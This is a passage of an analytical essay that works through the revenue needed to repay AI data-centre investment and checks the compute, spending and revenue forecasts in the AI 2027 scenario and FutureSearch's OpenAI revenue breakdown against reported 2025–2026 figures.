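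That condition makes the figure hard to accept as total revenue. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which would leave only $150 billion of the $650 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. If half of the investment went on chips that last five years, replacing them would cost $500 billion a year. The $650 billion could be right if it counts only what remains after such costs, but customers would then have to pay far more than $35 a month. In June 2026, JPMorgan raised its investment forecast to $5.5 trillion (Fortune, 2026), which would require revenue of about $700 billion at the same ratio.

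Two estimates from October 2026 are closer to Bain's in scale. The research firm Gartner calculated that data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). A total that stops in 2030 can be misleading, because a data centre that opens in 2029 will earn most of its revenue later. A Columbia Business School model instead estimates the annual revenue needed once the data centres are mature. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports that the model covers nearly $9 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032 and allows for cancelled projects.

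### The required-revenue formula

One formula makes the assumptions behind these estimates explicit:

required revenue = investment × yearly capital charge / share of revenue available for compute

The yearly capital charge is the fraction of the original price that the owner must receive each year to get the money back with a given return. It works like the payment on a mortgage. For a return *r* and a life of *n* years, with equal payments and nothing left to sell at the end,

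capital charge = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>).

With a 10% return and a five-year life, the annual charge is 26.4% of the investment, so the owner of a $100 billion cluster needs $26.4 billion a year. In the first year, $10 billion of this is the return and $16.4 billion repays part of the investment. That leaves $83.6 billion to recover, so the return falls to $8.4 billion in the second year, and the fifth payment clears the balance. If half of revenue is available for compute, customers must pay $26.4 billion / 0.5, or about $53 billion a year.

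| Life of the cluster | Yearly charge | Required revenue per year | Required revenue over the whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 billion | $80 billion | $241 billion |
| 5 years | $26 billion | $53 billion | $264 billion |
| 8 years | $19 billion | $37 billion | $300 billion |

If the cluster lasts longer, the revenue needed each year falls but the total rises, because the owner's money is tied up for longer. Cahn's rule gives a total of $200 billion however long the cluster lasts, because it includes no separate return for the owner.

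The other estimates can also be converted to the annual revenue needed for each $100 billion of data centres. Converting Cahn's figure assumes a five-year life, and converting Bain's assumes five years of constant annual spending.

| Estimate | Annual revenue per $100 billion invested |
|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management | $13 billion |
| Columbia model, from EconoTimes | $40 billion |
| Cahn | $40 billion |
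| Formula with a five-year life | $53 billion |
| Bain | $80 billion |

The worked example overstates the required revenue in one respect, because it assumes the building wears out as quickly as the chips. Lee and Greenbaum estimate that a building lasts about 20 years and power equipment 25 or more. With these lifetimes and their cost breakdown, in which chips and servers are 56% of the investment, the required revenue falls from $53 billion to about $40 billion. However, they warn that some data centres less than two years old may already lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

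The example understates running costs. If electricity and upkeep take a sixth of what the lab pays for compute, only about 42% of its revenue is left to cover the investment. Required revenue then rises from $53 billion to about $63 billion.

A forecaster can also reverse the formula to estimate how much investment a given revenue could support. At $53 billion of revenue per $100 billion cluster, the revenue multiple (investment divided by annual revenue) is 1.9. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion in October 2026 would support about $150 billion of data centres if it stayed at that level for five years. With a three-year life, it would support about $100 billion.

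### How long a chip earns money

Cahn predicted in 2024 that better chips would make existing ones lose value faster than buyers expected. O'Shei (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI infrastructure does not amortize like concrete*, against an essay by Matteo Raso that spreads $5 trillion of investment over twenty years and gets a manageable $250 billion a year. O'Shei assumes chips need replacing every four years, and some after one to three. Over four years, the same $5 trillion would cost $1.25 trillion a year, before any return.

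Twenty years is clearly too long for chips, but most still work after four. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the claim that they last one to three years to a single online post quoting an unnamed Alphabet engineer. Better evidence comes from Delta, an American research cluster, whose operators replaced 0.36% of their A100 chips and 0.82% of their H100s a year. Google's cloud service retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after it began offering them, and they still worked.

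Falling rents are a bigger threat to a chip's value. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent in the summer of 2023 and $4.77 in mid-2024. The hourly rate on one-year contracts fell to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026 as demand exceeded supply. Cahn was right that rents would keep falling after 2024. He also expected competition to push them towards the cost of running the chips, but the short-term rent was still $2.75 an hour in September 2026, while Zeoli puts the running cost at about $0.40.

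The date of purchase also matters in Zeoli's figures. An H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it repaid its price within two years. A buyer who paid the same amount but received $2.35 an hour from the start would earn about $12,000 a year, or 30% of the price. A 10% annual return requires yearly earnings of 26% of the price if the chip earns for five years and 40% if it earns for three, so this buyer would reach it over five years but not over three. At $1.70 an hour, the chip would have to earn for more than seven years to reach the same return.

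Lee and Greenbaum consider chip life the most influential assumption in estimates of total AI investment. They give a usual range of four to six years and note that rents for older chips suggest five to six years or more. But they point out that a shortage of computing power may be keeping those rents high. A forecaster who uses today's rents to justify a six-year life is partly assuming that the shortage will last.

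The public dispute is mostly about accounting. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation on their equipment by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's Satya Nadella replied that software can keep old hardware productive. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that even if old chips still work, the accounts can be wrong and the investment unprofitable. Depreciating chips over more years raises reported profit in the early years but does not change what customers pay. Required revenue depends on how long a chip earns money and how much it earns.

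### Whose revenue counts

The revenue a data centre supports depends on who sells its computing power and in what form. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that a cloud company can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year by renting out a gigawatt of AI computing. In 2026 it wrote that a lab could earn $100 billion a year from a gigawatt by selling access to its models. The second figure applies only to chips that serve paying customers at current prices, but labs use many of their chips for research and training. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue was only about $6.5 billion per gigawatt of its total capacity.

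Adding the two kinds of revenue would count some money twice, since the lab pays its rent out of what customers pay the lab. Cahn avoids this by counting only the final customer's payment, but his definition can miss AI revenue inside large companies. Meta does not rent its chips to others and uses many of them to choose which advertisements people see. If better choices bring in more advertising, the chips have produced revenue that Meta does not report as AI revenue. Rajgopal notes that outsiders cannot see this value and that management's forecasts of it tend to be optimistic.

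Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, objected to Cahn's first article on similar grounds. According to Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*, he argued that nearly all software would come to include AI, so $50 billion of chips should be compared with the $5 trillion that the world spends on information technology each year. This was a reasonable reply in 2023, when Cahn's $200 billion was 4% of that spending. Cahn's $1.5 trillion for 2026 is 30% of it, or 13% if spread out at $630 billion a year. Most of the $5 trillion already pays for existing products and staff, so customers would have to spend more or cut something else to cover the AI data centres.

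A company that uses AI to save $10 million might pay $2 million for the service, and only the $2 million helps to repay the data centre. If the company owns the data centre, as when a large technology company uses its own to write software or answer customers with AI, the full saving counts towards repaying it.

### Judging a growing company by its future revenue

A company that is growing quickly has to build before its customers arrive, so its current revenue will always look too small next to its spending. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about $100 billion of capital spending in 2025, mostly by their cloud partners, against expected revenue of $20 billion. Their revenue had been tripling every year. If every $100 billion invested requires $53 billion of revenue, one more tripling, to $60 billion, would pay for the 2025 data centres.

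But the labs kept building data centres in 2025, so the reply works only if revenue grows faster than spending. In this example, each year revenue triples and capital spending grows 1.5x.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $100 billion | $150 billion | $225 billion | $338 billion |
| Required revenue for everything built since 2025 | $53 billion | $132 billion | $251 billion | $429 billion |
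| Revenue | $20 billion | $60 billion | $180 billion | $540 billion |

If revenue tripled each year, it would be enough to pay for the data centres by 2028. If it only doubled each year, it would reach $160 billion by then, less than 40% of the amount required. If revenue and data-centre spending both tripled each year, revenue would never catch up.

In a broader version of this argument, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated in 2025 that AI's effect on American productivity would earn owners of capital $8 trillion in today's money, with a range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion (Fortune, 2025). Lee and Greenbaum's baseline for worldwide AI investment from 2026 to 2031 is $7.6 trillion. The gains could be large enough to cover that cost, especially if other countries' gains are included, but much of the income may go to companies that use AI rather than those that own data centres.

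Revenue has so far grown faster than the 2025 estimate assumed. By July 2026, the two labs' combined run rate was six times their expected 2025 revenue. Cahn wrote that month that AI coding had created a clearer way to pay for data centres than existed when he began. Spending also grew quickly. His required revenue, spread over five years, rose from about $330 billion a year in mid-2025 to $630 billion in mid-2026. The ratio of required revenue to the labs' revenue fell from 16 to five, but the gap between the two grew from about $310 billion to $510 billion.

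The largest technology companies have been able to cover much of that difference from their other businesses. This will become harder if JPMorgan is right that in 2027 these companies will have capital spending of more than $1.1 trillion and generate just over $900 billion in cash from their operations.

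## AI 2027: a compute budget derived from a share of world supply

Cahn, Bain and JPMorgan compared AI spending with the revenue needed to repay it. A forecaster can also start from supply, by estimating how many chips the world can make and how many of them one lab will get. This top-down calculation doesn't require a revenue figure.

AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses humans at virtually every mental task by the end of 2027, gets its compute budget this way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with several supplements. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, one of those supplements, multiplied the growth of world compute by the growth of the leading company's share, then divided by the improvement in price-performance:

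growth in the leader's computing power = 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4x a year

growth in the leader's spending = 3.4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.4x a year

### Counting the world's chips

Dean estimated that the world had 10 million H100e in March 2025 and would have 100 million by December 2027. He expected chips to improve by 1.35x a year and the number of chips made, measured by their total area, to grow by 1.65x. Together these give 2.2x, which he rounded up to 2.25x.

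The first rate continues a historical trend measured by Epoch AI. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected the company's Rubin chip to have six times the H100's performance and 2.4 times its area. Performance per unit of area would therefore grow 2.5x over three years, or almost exactly 1.35x a year.

For the second rate, Dean looked for the slowest step in the supply chain. In 2023, AI chips took up at most 3% of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so that step had plenty of spare capacity. The tighter limits were high-speed memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors to that memory. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year. He divided that growth by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make, which leaves about 1.65x a year.

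| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e produced | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| H100e available worldwide | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Cost of owning one H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| World spending on AI data centres | $110 billion | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

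Dean expected TSMC's production lines to limit growth in the number of chips to about 1.25x a year after 2027. With chips still improving by 1.35x a year, the total computing power produced would grow only 1.7x a year. Forecasts that extend his work, such as Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which runs to 2031, need a lower growth rate for the later years unless TSMC expands faster than he expected.

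### The leading company's share

Dean put OpenAI's share of world compute at about 5% at the end of 2024, or 460,000 of 8.5 million H100e. This starting point came from OpenAI's spending. In online comments posted as romeo, he explained that a press report of OpenAI's costs suggested about $6 billion for compute in 2024. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, that pays for

$6 billion / ($2.50 × 8,766 hours) ≈ 274,000 H100s

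on average over the year. The published supplement uses an average of 250,000, which matches a lower figure of $5.4 billion, and assumes that OpenAI had far more by December. So even this top-down forecast begins with a bottom-up estimate of one lab.

In the forecast, OpenAI's share rises to 20% by the end of 2027. Anthropic's share rises from 4% to 11%, and that of the part of Google that develops frontier AI from 6% to 16%. The share of other users in the United States falls from 23% to 11%, and that of the rest of the world outside China from 18% to 11%. Dean argued that labs with tens of billions of dollars in revenue would persuade Microsoft, Amazon and others to build for them, which would crowd out smaller buyers.

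The lab's share of world supply is the weakest part of the calculation. Factory plans and chip designs support the estimate of world supply, but no comparable evidence shows how much of it one lab will get. Dean used several growth rates for the share. His summary uses 1.5x a year and his section on training runs uses 1.4x, while going from 5% to 20% in three years requires almost 1.6x. These rates lead to quite different budgets, assuming a starting budget of $6 billion in 2024 and a 1.4x annual improvement in price-performance.

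| Yearly growth in the leader's share | Growth in its computing power | Growth in its spending | Compute budget in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25x | 1.6x | $25 billion |
| 1.4x | 3.15x | 2.25x | $68 billion |
| 1.5x | 3.4x | 2.4x | $84 billion |
| 1.59x (5% to 20%) | 3.6x | 2.55x | $100 billion |

Three-quarters of the $100 billion budget depends on the leader taking a larger share of world supply. If its share stayed constant, its spending would only quadruple, even though world supply would grow more than elevenfold.

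### Revenue as a check on the budget

Dean projected revenue separately and set it beside the cost of compute. The last three rows below follow from his figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Compute cost | $1.8 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Growth factor of revenue | – | 4.0x | 3.5x | 3.2x | 3.1x |
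| Growth factor of compute cost | – | 3.3x | 2.7x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Revenue multiple | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Revenue growth decays mildly in this projection, which starts from OpenAI's revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. Those two totals give only one growth factor, so they can't show how fast growth was slowing. Dean assumed that growth would slow gradually and that AI agents able to work like remote employees would keep it above 3x. He also cited FutureSearch's product-by-product forecast, in which the leading company reaches $100 billion a year in mid-2027.

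Revenue does not enter the formula for the compute budget. If Dean had expected $70 billion of revenue in 2027 instead of $140 billion, the same supply and share would still have given $100 billion of compute. The revenue line shows whether the company could plausibly pay for it. In 2024 and 2025, compute costs $2 billion a year more than the company earns, a gap investors can easily cover. By 2027, revenue exceeds compute costs by $40 billion, though the company must also cover staff and other expenses.

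The two sides are partly linked, because Dean used expected revenue to argue that labs would win a larger share. If revenue had fallen short, he would have had less reason to expect a share of 20%. But he linked them by judgement and gave no rule for how much the share should fall.

Applying the 2024 multiple of 1.5 to Dean's revenue forecast would instead give a budget of $210 billion for 2027. At the prices Dean's figures imply, that would rent about 23 million H100e, or roughly a third of the world's average stock that year. The multiple has to fall in his forecast because revenue grows about 3.3x a year, while the supply the leader can afford grows only about 2.6x. If supply grew faster or the lab took a larger share, the multiple would fall more slowly.

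The $100 billion is a yearly cost, but in the supplement, the leading company also buys its own data centres, spending about $90 billion from late 2026 to acquire 6% of the world's compute. If all of that counted towards the 2027 budget, only $10 billion would remain for renting the other 14%. The table must therefore spread most of the purchase price over later years, and the company would need much more cash in 2027 than its compute cost for that year.

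### Mismatches within the supplement

A second table, on how the leading company uses its compute, has different spending figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost in the financial table | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Spending in the usage table | $5.4 billion | $12.5 billion | $30 billion | $120 billion |
| Average H100e in use | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 10.75 million |
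| Hourly price implied by the financial table | $2.74 | $1.83 | $1.14 | $1.06 |
| Hourly price implied by the usage table | $2.47 | $1.43 | $0.86 | $1.27 |

The 2027 figures in the usage table are the total spending and average chip count over four quarters, with quarterly spending of $20 billion, $25 billion, $30 billion and $45 billion. Both tables use the same chip counts, so dividing each table's spending by chips and hours gives its implied price per chip-hour.

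The financial table is better to use. Its implied price falls every year, by an average of 1.37x, close to the 1.4x in Dean's formula. In the usage table, the price drops to $0.86 and then rises by nearly half in 2027, although Dean expected chips to become 1.2x more cost-effective that year. Spending in the usage table also quadruples in 2027, although the text predicts slower spending growth as labs design their own chips.

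The text has a smaller error in the conversion from computing power to dollars. It describes dividing 3.4 by a price-performance improvement of 1.5 to get 2.4, but the quotient is 2.27. Dividing by 1.4 gives 2.43, so 1.4 is almost certainly the intended figure. A footnote supports this by listing improvements of about 1.5x a year followed by 1.2x in 2027, which average 1.4x. Using 1.5 throughout would lower the 2027 budget from $84 billion to $70 billion.

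Dean also overstated the past growth of OpenAI's compute spending, giving it as 11x to 22x a year from 2022 to 2024. He assumed that the $100 million spent on training GPT-4 was 20–40% of compute spending in 2022, and compared the implied total with $5.4 billion in 2024. That increase took two years, so yearly growth was 3.3x to 4.6x. The error doesn't affect the forecast, but it makes the expected slowdown to 2.4x look much sharper than it is.

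The revenue figures are also inconsistent, and this matters more for scoring. A company whose revenue grows 3.2x in a year earns about 59% of its year-end run rate during that year. Revenue of $14 billion in 2025 and $45 billion in 2026 therefore implies year-end run rates of about $24 billion and $75 billion. But elsewhere the supplement gives a run rate of $50 billion for the end of 2026, and the scenario gives $18 billion for 2025 and $55 billion for 2026. A lab could match the scenario's run rate and still fall well short of the revenue in the financial table.

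### OpenBrain and the scenario's assumptions

AI 2027 calls the company in these tables OpenBrain, an invented name, to avoid singling out a real company, and places its rivals three to nine months behind. Dean used OpenAI's history for the early figures and assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would stay ahead.

Dean, again as romeo, described OpenBrain's revenue as roughly the highest figure among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind's AI business, xAI and others, so it is still not a forecast of OpenAI's revenue. This definition makes a high forecast easier to meet. If two labs each had an independent 30% chance of reaching $45 billion, there would be a 51% chance that at least one did. Dean added that the most capable lab might not be the one with the most revenue, so the definition is approximate.

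AI 2027 also describes one likely course of events, on the faster side, not a median forecast. Dean agreed that $140 billion would be a poor median forecast for 2027, but thought it might even be conservative if AI improved as quickly as in the scenario.

Dean's estimates of world supply and company shares depend least on the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, co-author Lifland recalled that Dean did much of the compute work early and the team then "ported" it into the story. The scenario did affect the supply estimate slightly, because Dean assumed that AI would help design chips in 2027, which raises their average performance per unit of area from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. Without this assumption, the estimate for the end of 2027 would be about 95 million H100e instead of 100 million.

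The sections on compute use and finances depend much more on the scenario. In the usage table, the share of OpenBrain's compute that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, because the company uses more of its chips to automate its own research. Revenue still triples in 2027. Dividing revenue by the chips that serve customers gives about $48,000 per H100e in 2024, $40,000 in 2026 and $78,000 in 2027. Revenue per chip would have to nearly double in a year, which is plausible only if the models become far more valuable or far cheaper to run.

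### The forecasts for 2025

OpenAI was the leading lab by revenue in 2025 and probably also by compute. Epoch AI reports that its cloud spending grew 2.4x, as Dean predicted, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. The financial table's forecast of $16 billion for its 2025 compute cost was almost exact, while the usage table's $12.5 billion was 23% too low.

Dean's forecast of world supply was also close. He forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. Of those, about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. His growth rate was less accurate, as he forecast 2.1x growth during 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the stock of chips sold tripled. His estimate for the end of 2024 was higher than Epoch AI's,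 so the two errors largely cancelled out.

Dean's table of training runs puts the leading lab at 9% of 18 million H100e in late 2025, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million for OpenAI, about 9% of the chips sold and 10–15% of those in operation.

How accurate the revenue forecast was depends on the measure. OpenAI's run rate reached about $20 billion, more than the scenario's $18 billion but less than the $24 billion implied by the financial table. According to You and Bye, the run rate was about $5.5 billion at the start of the year and $13 billion in August. Smooth growth between these points would give about $12 billion of revenue for 2025, below the forecast of $14 billion.

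The assumption of one clear leader did worst. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, close behind OpenAI, and Anthropic had 1.19 million. DeepMind's range is 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may well have had more than OpenAI. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose a single leader in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and that changing this later would have meant rewriting much of the story. He thought that if they had guessed compute would stay spread out, they should have foreseen a close race. Dean's own shares put Google close behind OpenAI even in 2027, which might have been a warning.

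### The forecasts for 2026

In 2026, one company had the highest revenue and another spent the most on compute. Anthropic earned $33.3 billion in the first nine months. If October's annual run rate of $81 billion held through the last quarter, its revenue for the year would be about $54 billion, compared with Dean's forecast of $45 billion. Subtracting the cloud platforms' cut at the 2025 proportions would leave about $50 billion, still above the forecast.

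OpenAI spends more than Anthropic. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that put the company's compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion. That is 25% more than the $40 billion in the financial table and two-thirds more than the $30 billion in the usage table. Anthropic spent about $19 billion in nine months and would reach $29 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matched the third.

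| 2026 | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, as forecast | $45 billion | $40 billion | 0.9 |
| Anthropic | about $54 billion | about $29 billion | 0.5 |
| OpenAI | about $35 billion | about $50 billion | 1.4 |
| Highest figure in each column | about $54 billion | about $50 billion | 0.9 |

OpenBrain's ratio of compute spending to revenue, 0.9, matches OpenAI's compute bill divided by Anthropic's revenue, but neither lab's own ratio is close to it. Multiplying Anthropic's revenue by 0.9 overestimates its compute spending by two-thirds. The same calculation for OpenAI gives $32 billion, more than a third below its planned spending. Dean's forecast is therefore a better guide to the largest compute budget in the industry than to the budget of any particular lab.

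Early in the year, the AI 2027 team raised a related puzzle in the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Simple trend lines put Anthropic's revenue run rate at $100 billion by the end of 2026 and OpenAI's at $60 billion. The team found it hard to believe that Anthropic could earn so much more than OpenAI with less compute, unless it gave up research and training or had much higher margins. By autumn, the run rates were $81 billion and $50 billion, and Anthropic was spending a far smaller share of its revenue on compute than a year before, which suggests that compute limits revenue only loosely.

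The forecast of computing power has held up better than the forecast of its price. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to grow by about 4x in 2026. Smooth growth at that rate would give OpenAI an average of 3.8 million H100e over the year, close to the 4 million in Dean's usage table. At $50 billion for the year, each H100e would cost about $1.50 an hour, compared with the $1.14 implied by the financial table. Epoch AI reported that rents for AI chips had risen by around 30% in 2026 as supply tightened.

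Epoch AI expected the world's computing capacity to grow by 2x to 3x in 2026, which would bring total chip sales to between 40 million and 60 million H100e by the end of the year. Dean forecast 40 million, the bottom of that range. He expected world spending on AI data centres to be $600 billion, but the actual figure is probably nearer $1 trillion. If supply ends the year close to his forecast, buyers will have paid far more per chip than he assumed.

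At 4x growth, OpenAI would have about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, or 12–17% of all chips sold. Dean's table of training runs lists a 14% share for the period beginning in April 2026. Although the share was the least supported part of his method, it has so far been one of the more accurate.

### The authors' own grading

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published its first scores for its scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The scores measure how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. The score across all the numerical predictions was about 65%. Revenue was slightly ahead and compute was "mostly on pace". The project suspected that the largest training run was behind, because it thought no lab had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

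Averaging the scores by category hides some of the compute forecast's success. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, but the authors first averaged within each category so that compute would not dominate. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean rose to 75% and the median to 84%. Averaging by category makes sense for judging AI progress as a whole, since they were more uncertain about what a given amount of compute would achieve than about the amount itself.

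The grading put revenue and company valuations in the same category. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario's leading company reached in June. According to a reply posted at Second Thoughts, an 80% score sometimes quoted for revenue is the average of the scores for revenue and valuation, and revenue alone had moved further ahead since the grading.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It had removed the compute predictions for late 2025 from the calculation, so the increase does not mean that the compute forecast had improved. One of the project's three methods for predicting when AI will be able to replace a lab's programmers now starts from the leading lab's revenue run rate and estimates how that revenue rises as the lab's models become more capable. For the current growth rate, the project used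 5x to 7x a year, about twice what Dean had assumed for 2026, even though it expected Anthropic's 10x growth to slow soon.

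## FutureSearch's breakdown of $100 billion in annual revenue

In AI 2027, the leading lab's revenue grows tenfold between 2025 and 2027. FutureSearch, which helped write parts of the scenario, tried to work out which products could bring in that much money. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* describes how OpenAI's run rate could rise from about $7 billion in early 2025 to $100 billion by mid-2027.

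| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth over the period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8x | 1.8x |
| Enterprise | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6x | 2.4x |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125x | 7.9x |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3x | 3.1x |

The last column assumes steady growth over 28 months. Consumer revenue comes from personal ChatGPT subscriptions, and enterprise revenue comes from tools that help employees with their work. Agents are AI systems that do all or most of a job with little supervision. They bring in two-thirds of the 2027 total, and without them OpenAI would reach only $32 billion.

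The table's rows add up to $94.5 billion, but the text gives $99 billion. The difference may be sales through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. The table has no row for the API because FutureSearch had rejected it as a major source of growth. But FutureSearch's wider forecast from May 2025, *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026*, includes about $5 billion of API revenue by mid-2027.

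Even the higher total falls short of what AI 2027 needed. If revenue grows 3.1x a year, a run rate of $99 billion in mid-2027 gives about $104 billion for the whole year, a quarter less than Dean's $140 billion.

### The falling record time

FutureSearch argued that such growth would be fast but would fit a historical pattern. The time the fastest-growing companies took to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue had been falling by about 40% a decade.

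| Company | Reached $1 billion | Reached $100 billion | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1990 | 2018 | 28 |
| Amazon | 1997 | 2015 | 18 |
| Google | 2003 | 2017 | 14 |
| Facebook | 2009 | 2021 | 12 |
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | 2017 | 2023 | 6 |

FutureSearch lists 11 years for Facebook, although the dates it gives are 12 years apart. The error hardly matters, since a curve fitted to the five companies falls by just over 40% a decade with either figure. For a company that reached $1 billion in 2023, as OpenAI did, the curve predicts a little under five years to reach $100 billion, which would be late 2027 rather than the middle of the year. Without ByteDance, the curve predicts 2028 or 2029.

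The choice of companies is a bigger problem. A list made in 2025 can include a company that reached $1 billion in 2017 only if it grew to $100 billion within eight years. One that grew as slowly as Google would not get there until 2031. Recent entries would therefore look fast even if companies in general were growing no faster than before. The list also leaves out every company that reached $1 billion and then stalled, so it can't be used to estimate the odds that OpenAI would keep growing.

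FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, had doubts too. In an interview for Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*, he said that reaching $100 billion in four years would mean beating ByteDance by a wide margin and would require a monopoly, which was far from guaranteed.

A different company, Anthropic, now looks likely to break the record by more than the trend implied. Its run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $81 billion 22 months later. On the trend, it would have taken about four years to reach $100 billion.

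### Pricing agents against wages

The agents row depends on a comparison with wages. FutureSearch argued that if an agent can replace an employee, the seller can charge a large fraction of that employee's salary and still save the customer money. It considered five kinds of agent: assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers, software engineers and researchers. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly considering charging $2,000 a month for basic agents, $10,000 for software developers and $20,000 for "PhD-level research".

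At those prices, $62.6 billion a year would not require many customers. Selling 2.6 million agents at $2,000 a month would be enough, as would about 260,000 at $20,000. An assistant at $200 a month, the price of ChatGPT Pro, would need 26 million subscribers.

But a wage only sets the most a customer would pay. Suppose an agent does the work of someone who earns $5,000 a month and costs $500 a month to run. A lab with no competitors could charge close to $5,000. If several labs sell similar agents, the price will fall towards $500, and the same amount of work will bring in a tenth of the revenue.

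FutureSearch used this reasoning against the API. Schwarz called it a race to the bottom on price, because customers could switch providers "on a dime". The breakdown doesn't explain why agents would escape the same competition. Companies might find it harder to replace an agent once it is part of their daily work, but the effect would have to be strong to keep prices near wages.

### The dispute on LessWrong

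Readers raised several of these problems on the online forum LessWrong soon after AI 2027 came out. *Comments on "AI 2027"* (Randaly, 2025) called $140 billion in 2027 implausible, since OpenAI expected only $125 billion in 2029. FutureSearch had also estimated 27 million paying ChatGPT subscribers for April 2025, when the real number was 20 million. The post adds that the breakdown seems to assume OpenAI would have a near-monopoly on agents, though it had no clear technical lead.

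Dean, replying as romeo, said that the exact breakdown mattered less than the basic calculation of monthly price times number of subscribers. He could easily imagine a business on the scale of Microsoft's Office division if agents became as reliable as in the scenario. He didn't think a monopoly was necessary, because OpenBrain was far enough ahead of its rivals to win a large share of the market.

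Randaly answered that OpenBrain's lead was only three to nine months, and that large companies often take longer than that to agree to a six-figure software purchase. Randaly also argued that the subscriber error mattered because it came from the only period anyone could check, and a method that overstated growth in that period might well overstate it in others.

In another thread, a commenter objected that the claim that AI companies triple their revenue each year seemed to rest on two data points, OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024. A defender of the trend conceded that the data covered only about two years, but noted that it included several revenue figures for each year. Dean, posting as romeo, pointed to FutureSearch's breakdown as separate support and wrote that he found $100 billion plausible given the scenario's capabilities, even without the tripling trend.

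That reply is only partly convincing. The breakdown does not extrapolate total revenue, but it still requires agent revenue to grow nearly eightfold each year from $0.5 billion, and there was even less data on agents than on OpenAI as a whole.

Randaly also doubted that investors would cover the gap between revenue and spending, and predicted that OpenAI would never again raise as much as it just had. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation*. That was about three times the roughly $40 billion that commenters had been discussing.

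### Why a conditional forecast is not a budget

Dean defended the $140 billion as a figure for the best-selling lab, assuming AI progressed at the scenario's pace. Randaly accepted that assumption but still disagreed, expecting companies to take longer to turn better AI into purchases.

An unconditional forecast also has to allow for the possibility that the condition fails. Eli Lifland wrote in the same discussion that each of the scenario's authors gave at least a 20% chance to AI matching the best human programmers by 2027. Suppose the chance is 20%, and revenue would be $99 billion if this happened and $35 billion if it didn't. Expected revenue is then

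0.2 × $99 billion + 0.8 × $35 billion ≈ $48 billion.

A forecaster who assumed $99 billion in revenue would be using twice the expected figure, and would have a four-in-five chance of being too high by a factor of nearly three. AI 2027 puts that year's compute budget at 0.7 times revenue, so the budget would be $69 billion instead of $34 billion.

FutureSearch's own median forecast for OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 was $39 billion, with an 80% chance that it would fall between $11 billion and $70 billion. FutureSearch therefore put the chance of reaching $99 billion below 10%. In the median case, agents brought in only $3.7 billion, mostly from 1.1 million people paying $200 a month for assistants, and no company bought AI software engineers.

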